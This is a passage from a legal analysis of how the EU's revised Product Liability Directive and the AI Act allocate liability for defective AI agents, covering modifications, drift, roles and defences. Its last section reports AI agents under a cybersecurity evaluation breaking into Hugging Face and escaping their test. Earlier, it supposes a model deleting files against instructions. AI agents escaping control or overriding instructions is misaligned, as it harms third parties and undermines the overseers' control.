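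Their scale is therefore most useful as a guide to how likely a change is to create new hazards. Caution is also needed with their broader claim that whoever becomes a "new provider" under the AI Act should always be a "new manufacturer" under the Directive. They add that the other conditions of Article 8(2) must be met, and one of these concerns the original manufacturer's control, which weakens the match between the two roles. The Commission's guidelines state that they do not apply to liability law, so a reseller that stays far below one third of the training compute cannot rely on that figure against an injured customer.

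### When the manufacturer agreed to the change

Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that authorises or consents to a modification has control of it (Article 4(5)). Many model developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer's servers train an adapted version of the model, and the customer uses that version through the developer's interface. The developer has arguably consented to the modification by selling the service and running the training. If so, Article 8(2) does not make the customer a manufacturer of the adapted model.

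This is an inference from the Directive's wording, but Izquierdo Grau (2026) supports part of it in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, concluding that a product stays within the manufacturer's control when a third party modifies it with authorisation. Hacker and Holweg, in discussing who pays for harm from modified models, assume that the original provider no longer has any control over the models. The Commission comes closest to the problem in a footnote to its guidelines, where it says that when a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, control of the weights may matter in deciding which of them modified the model for the purposes of the AI Act.

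A developer could object that it agreed only to fine-tuning in general and never saw what the customer was building. That argument is stronger if the developer's terms prohibit medical uses and the customer ignored them. But if the developer consented, it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the original model, because Article 11(2)(d) removes that defence for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control.

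Open models are harder to classify. A licence that permits modification authorises it, but the developer never learns how others have changed their copies and cannot correct them. A court would probably require more specific consent before holding the developer liable for a stranger's changes.

The customer may still be a manufacturer because it has arguably developed a product of its own. A court might hesitate to accept this, since Article 8(2) would have little purpose if everyone who modified a product had also "developed" one. Branding is a firmer basis, because a reseller that sells the adapted agent under its own name presents itself as the manufacturer, regardless of who agreed to the changes.

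Consent also has to come from the manufacturer of the product in question. A developer that sells fine-tuning consents to changes to its own model, but not to changes to the integrator's agent. If the reseller puts the adapted model into the household agent without the integrator's consent, the reseller has modified the agent outside the integrator's control, and Article 8(2) can still apply.

### A wrong medicine reminder

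Suppose the reseller runs the agent on its own servers with a model that anyone can download, and fine-tunes that model without asking anyone. An hour after an 82-year-old customer takes her blood-pressure tablets, the agent tells her to take them again. She faints and breaks her hip.

A reminder that comes at the wrong time is more like a faulty smoke alarm than the newspaper column on horseradish in *Krone*, so the customer has a good answer if the reseller argues that a reminder is only information. Article 7(2)(i) deals with products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, and recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm, which also only provides information.

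The modification is very probably substantial, because an agent for files and payments now manages medicines, the integrator's risk assessment did not foresee this, and a mistake can now injure someone. The outcome would be the same if the reseller had only written "remind the user to take her tablets" into the system prompt, since the fallback test depends on the product's purpose and hazards, not on how the change was made. The reseller is therefore a manufacturer, and the customer can claim compensation from it for her injury.

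Article 11(1)(g) gives the reseller a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. If the defect is in the integrator's calendar program, which moves every appointment by an hour when the clocks change, the defence looks promising because the reseller never changed that program. The customer could reply that an hour's error did little harm when the agent was booking roofers, and that the reseller made it dangerous by relying on the calendar for medicines.

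The defence is much harder to use if the fault lies in the model. Fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model, and each weight contributes to many answers. Some methods add a small set of new weights and leave the original ones unchanged, but the new weights still influence the model's output. No part of a fine-tuned model is clearly unaffected in the way that a car's brakes are unaffected by a new radio.

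A court could instead ask whether the modification affected the error. Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and modified models. If the original gives a wrong dose time in 2 of 1,000 tests and the reseller's version does so in 30, the modification is the likely cause and the defence fails. If both fail equally often, the reseller can reasonably argue that the defect was already there. This argument does not quite fit the Directive's wording, which refers to an unaffected part rather than an unchanged error rate. The customer could also still argue that the defect was using such a model for medicines at all. The reseller also needs access to the original model, which may no longer exist, so Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary archive of unmodified models.

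The integrator and the model developer can try to avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied their products (Article 11(1)(c)). This will be difficult if the tests show that the original model made the same mistake. If the original model and the modification are both defective and both contributed to the injury, the makers of both are liable.

If the integrator had approved the medicine version and the reseller sold it under its own brand, the integrator could no longer defend itself on the ground that the defect arose later. The reseller would be a manufacturer because of its branding, but the defence in Article 11(1)(g) is reserved for people who modify a product "as referred to in Article 8(2)", meaning outside the manufacturer's control. Read literally, this leaves a reseller that got permission with fewer defences than one that did not. A customer could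 also try to deny an unauthorised reseller this defence by relying on its branding rather than its modification.

### Agents that learn and drift

Some agents change without anyone releasing a new version. The program may save notes about earlier tasks and add them to later requests, which changes the agent's behaviour but not the model's weights. Less commonly, a company keeps training the model on data from the agent's use. According to Recital 40, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification.

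When an agent changes by learning, the change should normally count as the manufacturer's own, because the manufacturer designed the agent to learn. Izquierdo Grau infers from recital 32 that a decision the product makes autonomously does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A user whose habits shape the agent's memory does not supply a modified product to anyone. But if the integrator had switched learning off and the reseller switched it on, that would be the reseller's modification.

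Nannini and colleagues divide changes to an agent into three groups under the AI Act. Behaviour that the provider foresaw, tested and documented, such as choosing from a fixed list of tools, is not a substantial modification. Training the weights on new data after release may be one if the provider did not plan it. Their hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent accumulates memories, finds new ways to combine its tools and moves beyond the uses anyone assessed.

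The test for software updates in the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, requires an unforeseen change, a new or greater hazard and a fresh supply of the product. Nannini and colleagues argue that drift does not fit this test, because it is a continuous process rather than an event, and nobody supplies the agent again. Recital 40 of the Directive solves part of the problem by treating the modified product as supplied when the modification "is actually made". But an agent that has changed a little every day for a year has no obvious moment of modification. Nannini and colleagues propose saving dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing it when its behaviour moves too far from the original baseline.

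Drift rarely changes whom the victim can sue, since a manufacturer that still controls the agent's software is liable for its later defects anyway. Drift matters more for timing.

### A new product and a new ten-year period

Claims under the Directive expire ten years after the manufacturer places the product on the market, or after 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to emerge. A substantial modification creates a new product, so a new ten-year period begins when someone supplies the modified version or puts it into service (Article 17(1)(b)). Smaller updates do not restart the period.

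The same principle can bring an older agent under the new rules. If the integrator launched the household agent in September 2026 and the reseller first supplied its medicine version in March 2027, the Directive governs claims about that version, and the ten years run until March 2037. Article 17 does not specify whether the new period also applies to the integrator. It would be fairer to apply it only to companies responsible for the modification, because otherwise an unrelated company could keep extending the integrator's liability by modifying the agent.

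A manufacturer can also restart the period through its own updates. Under the AI Act, by contrast, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, according to the Commission's guidelines as summarised in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A developer's major update could therefore create a new product under the Directive but not a new model under the AI Act.

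Izquierdo Grau considers a fixed ten-year limit poorly suited to products that keep learning, but accepts that it may be long enough because technology becomes obsolete so quickly. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, had proposed lifting the limit for damage caused by machine learning unless the manufacturer could prove that the defect was present from the start, but the legislators did not adopt the idea. For agents launched shortly before 9 December 2026, the more urgent issue is when the new rules start to apply. For the new rules to apply, a family whose agent began deleting photographs in 2027 would have to show that the agent had changed substantially after that date.

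## Do the AI Act's provider and deployer roles settle who is the manufacturer?

Companies that build or use AI agents in Europe already have to work out their roles under the AI Act, but those roles only partly settle who is the manufacturer under the Directive. They almost settle it for a company that supplies a finished agent, because recital 13 of the Directive treats AI system providers as manufacturers. They are a much less reliable guide for other companies, and the role of deployer, a business that uses an agent in its work, does not correspond to that of manufacturer.

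### How the roles line up

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent is a system, so an agent that runs on another company's model involves a model provider, a system provider and a deployer, each with its own duties. The table compares the main roles defined in *Article 3* of the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's official online text, with those in the Directive.

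| AI Act role | Who holds it | Role under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer of a general-purpose model | Very probably manufacturer of a component |
| System provider | The integrator, or a company that has an agent built and sells it under its own name | Manufacturer |
| Deployer | A business that uses the agent | None |
| Importer | An EU company that first supplies a system bearing a foreign company's name | Importer |
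| Authorised representative | Someone in the EU with a foreign provider's written mandate | Authorised representative |

Even the roles of system provider and manufacturer do not match exactly. A provider must develop a system, or have it developed, and also supply it or put it into service under its own name. Under the Directive, developing the product is enough to make a company a manufacturer. If a software studio builds an agent that a furniture chain sells under the chain's name, only the chain is a provider under the AI Act, but both companies are manufacturers under the Directive.

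The authorised representatives in the last row of the table could help people with a claim against a foreign model developer. Article 54 of the AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint one before they supply a general-purpose model in the EU, with an exception for some open models. The Directive makes such representatives liable too, so a consumer whose agent failed because of a defective American model may have someone to sue in the EU, even if the integrator has no representative there.

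### When another company takes over the provider's role

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways a company can become the provider of someone else's system. The company can put its name on a high-risk system, substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or change the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes so. The third would apply to a company that starts using a general office agent to rank job applicants.

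These rules resemble the Directive's rules on branding and modification, which is why Hacker and Holweg want the new provider and the new manufacturer to be the same party. But Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to the household agent. A telephone company that rebrands the agent still becomes a manufacturer under the Directive.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the original company stops being the provider of that particular system, whereas under the Directive it remains a manufacturer alongside the new one and is still liable if the product was already defective. The AI Act also lets a company that puts its name on a high-risk system agree with the original provider on who performs which duties, but no such agreement reduces what an injured person can claim under the Directive.

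A company can also become a provider without becoming a manufacturer. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions and marketing, so the company that ranks applicants has changed the purpose without modifying the software. Article 8(2) of the Directive requires a modification of the product, and a new use alone may not be one. The rejected applicant would have no claim under the Directive anyway, because it does not cover discrimination by itself as damage.

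Article 25 also starts to apply later than the Directive. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. CERRE says the AI Office's planned guidelines will also cover these value-chain rules.

Integrators may find the information duties more useful than the roles. An original provider that loses its role under Article 25 must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools for high-risk systems must also agree in writing with the provider on the information and access the provider needs. This requirement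 exempts suppliers of free open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. For agents that are not high-risk, Article 53 has required most model developers since August 2025 to document their models' capabilities and limits for the companies that build on them.

Such documents could determine who ultimately pays for the loss of the family's photographs. If the developer had warned the integrator that the model sometimes deletes files against instructions, and the integrator added no check, the developer could plausibly blame the agent's design. If the developer knew of the problem but left it out of the documents, a court might make it pay a larger share of the compensation.

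### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A business does not become liable under the Directive by using a defective agent, no matter how carelessly. The injured person can still sue the business under national law, usually for breach of contract or for fault.

The position changes if the business makes the agent itself. Article 4(10)(c) counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (Article 11(1)(a)). But if nobody has supplied the product before, its first commercial use in the EU counts as putting it into service. A hobbyist who builds an agent for their own home can therefore use this defence, while a business that builds one for its work usually cannot.

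Suppose one care home buys a finished medicine-reminder agent, enters its residents' names and medication times, and switches it on. A second home rents access to a hosted model, and the home's staff write the instructions, connect the model to the medication records and bedside speakers, and program the checks. In each home, the agent announces the same dose twice and a resident collapses.

Under the Directive, the first resident can claim from the integrator but not from the home. The second resident can claim from the second home without proving that its staff were careless, and also from the model developer if the model was defective. The second home is probably both provider and deployer under the AI Act, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

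The Court of Justice's *Veedfald* (2001) would make it hard for the second home to argue that it sells care, not software. Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at a Danish hospital in November 1990. Staff flushed the kidney with a fluid that another hospital under the same public owner had made in its own dispensary. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable.

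The owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, the 1985 directive's term for releasing a product, because the fluid had never left its hospitals. It also argued that it had not made the fluid for an economic purpose, because public money paid for the treatment. The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated, and that it makes no difference to him whether the hospital made the fluid or bought it. The activity was still a business one despite the public funding, and the owner conceded that a private hospital would have been liable.

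The revised Directive keeps this result. Recital 26 covers products made for a publicly funded service, so a municipal care home is in the same position as a private one. The new definition may reach further than *Veedfald*, where the Court stressed that the patient had to come to the product, because putting into service requires only a first commercial use. If a warehouse's home-made agent sends a forklift into a passer-by, the passer-by does not have to be a customer.

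### Where configuring becomes developing

Entering tablet times is clearly use, and writing the program that runs a model's commands is clearly development. Many businesses do something in between, and the Directive has no threshold for these cases. For example, vendors sell agent builders in which a customer describes a task in ordinary language, ticks the tools the agent may use and presses a button.

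One sensible test is whether a finished product for the task existed before the customer started. If the vendor sells a reminder agent for care homes with blanks for names and times, a home that fills in the blanks is using the vendor's product. If the vendor sells only a tool for building agents, the home decides that the agent will handle medicines, which records it will read and whether a nurse must confirm each reminder. Those decisions largely determine whether the agent is safe, and a court could well call them development even if nobody at the home wrote any code.

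The home would reply that the vendor has all the expertise, and that a nurse who fills in a form is not a software developer in any ordinary sense. This argument is fair for a simple form with safe defaults, but weaker if the vendor's terms warn customers not to use the builder for medicines. Even if the home counted as a manufacturer, the vendor would remain liable for defects in the builder itself. If the home instead modifies a finished agent, the question is whether the modification is substantial.

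### Does a breach of the AI Act prove a defect?

The AI Act can also help an injured person prove a claim. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The claimant still has to show that the defect caused the damage.

Only some of the AI Act's duties are likely to qualify. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) separates requirements that shape the product, such as accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the quality of training data, from duties about the provider's processes, such as risk management and documentation. It doubts that breaching a process duty makes a product defective, and Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) similarly says that purely formal breaches will usually not be enough. However, the Freshfields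 article later gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption.

The distinction is sound, but Freshfields is wrong to count human oversight as a process. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise and interrupt them. An agent that nobody can stop lacks a safety feature, like a saw without an off switch. Recital 46 of the Directive also extends the presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation, so record-keeping is not just a process either.

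Duties on model developers are harder for claimants to use. The documentation duties in Article 53 are mainly about information. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models against cyberattacks, and Freshfields counts the article's cybersecurity rules among those that shape the product. But the AI Act defines systemic risks as large-scale dangers to things like public health and security, so a family that lost its photographs would struggle to show that legislators meant Article 55 to protect against that kind of loss. Someone hurt when a poorly secured model helped to shut down a hospital would have a better argument.

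A deployer's breach of its own duties under the AI Act should not create a presumption against the integrator. Article 26 requires businesses that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee them. If a care home ignores those duties, it breaks the law, but its breach does not make the product non-compliant. The breach may help to prove the home's fault under national law.

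For the first year or so after the Directive starts to apply, these distinctions will have little effect on high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses now start in December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028, about 12 and 20 months after the Directive. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the legislators postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late, as the Council of the European Union explains in the amending law. Until the rules apply, a claimant cannot point to a breach of them. A court might still treat them as a guide to what the public may expect, without presuming a defect.

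Other rules already apply, including the duties for general-purpose models, the prohibitions and most transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Reed Smith sees the General Product Safety Regulation as another possible source of the presumption, and *Recital 166* of the AI Act relies on that regulation to help keep ordinary AI products safe. The regulation is a weak substitute because it may not cover standalone software. Its central requirement is also simply that products be safe, so a claimant who can prove a breach of it has usually come close to proving a defect anyway.

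### Should deployers be liable too?

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have placed liability mainly on AI operators, meaning those who control an AI system's risks and benefit from its use. Operators of listed high-risk systems would have paid for harm even if they had been careful, unless it was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond their control. They would also have needed insurance, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. For other AI systems, the law would have presumed the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

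Wagner says two Commission departments disagreed over the idea before the Commission chose to update manufacturers' liability instead. He defends that choice, arguing that digital technology moves control from users to manufacturers. The driver of a self-driving car becomes a passenger, while the manufacturer decides how the car behaves and how safe to make it. Making the manufacturer pay for accidents gives it a reason to weigh those decisions properly.

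The argument works for a household agent, whose owner cannot inspect or retrain the model, but less well for many business deployers. A company that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts and lets it make payments without approval controls much of the risk, even if it bought the agent off the shelf. Wagner's own principle that liability should follow control would support making such a company liable too.

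The Commission addressed users in a separate AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 alongside the new product liability rules. The directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove fault and causation in national lawsuits against both providers and users. It would have created no new right to compensation, and Wagner saw no urgent need for it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* calls the overall result an inversion, in which the EU began with liability reform and ended with rules that companies must follow in advance.

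Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, argues that the revised Directive cannot fill the gap. In Bertolini's view, its liability is not really strict, because a claimant has to show that a product was less safe than people may expect, and judging this is much like judging negligence. Bertolini also expects lawsuits to remain expensive and unpredictable, because judges have wide discretion over when to presume a defect. The study adds that many claims are less worthwhile because the Directive excludes damage to the product itself, and that people harmed by an AI-based service have no claim against the service provider as such.

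Bertolini also objects that the Directive covers unsafe products, not ones that perform badly. A scanner that short-circuits and injures a patient is unsafe, but diagnostic software that misses a tumour may only have performed poorly. This objection goes too far, because a patient could rely on the smoke-alarm rule in Article 7(2)(i), just as the woman with the wrong medicine reminder could. Bertolini accepts that courts might stretch the concept of defect to cover such cases, but would rather not depend on their doing so.

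The study recommends making one company, which the victim can easily identify, strictly liable for a high-risk system. This would normally be the last company to use the system to serve the victim, and it could then recover its costs from the others. Parliament's 2020 proposal allowed several operators for one system, and Bertolini illustrates the problem this creates with a driver who has an AI-controlled artificial arm. If the car leaves the road, the cause might be the driver, the car, the arm's maintenance or its reading of nerve signals. Joint liability does not help until someone establishes which operators are liable.

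As an alternative, Bertolini would use the AI Act's terms and make both providers and deployers liable. If the agent was high-risk, the care home that bought it would have to compensate the resident and then try to recover the money from the integrator. The resident would not have to argue about whether the agent was defective, but a small home would have to buy insurance against failures in software it cannot examine. The family with the household agent would gain nothing, because its agent is not high-risk.

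The dispute returned to Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer must pay, and wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

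The Directive already treats a defective agent much like a defective charger, so anyone arguing for a new act has to show what the Directive leaves out. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation, so it cannot replace liability rules.

The division is only partly between parties. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss among the members of Parliament who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the centre-right and steered the 2020 proposal through Parliament. Uuk said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

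### The break-in at Hugging Face

Uuk and several of the politicians were thinking of recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Directive did not yet apply, but two of its limits would apply to a similar break-in in 2027.

Only natural persons can claim for their losses under the Directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, would have to sue under national law and would usually have to prove fault. If the agents had destroyed a hobbyist's private files on the platform, the hobbyist could in principle claim under the Directive.

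The developer would then raise the defence in Article 11(1)(a) against the hobbyist, arguing that it had neither sold the agents nor put them into service because it was still testing them. *Veedfald* gives this some support, because the Court accepted that the 1985 directive did not cover uses that the producer never intended, for example before manufacture is complete. The AI Act also excludes real-world testing from its definitions of placing on the market and putting into service if the company meets certain conditions. But that exclusion does not apply to the Directive, and a test whose agents escape into another company's systems may not meet the conditions.

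The hobbyist could answer that courts must read exemptions narrowly, and that the test is the agents' first commercial use because a developer tests its agents as part of its business. *Veedfald* also describes the exemption as mainly for cases where another person removes the product from production, whereas here the agents got out by themselves. But putting into service requires a first use in the EU, and a test on American servers may not count as a use there even if it does damage in Europe. The developer probably has the better argument for an unreleased agent. If the agent ran on a model that the developer already sold in Europe, the hobbyist could instead try a claim based on a defect in the model.

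Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development could remove this obstacle for the hobbyist. It would help Hugging Face only if the new act also allowed companies to claim.
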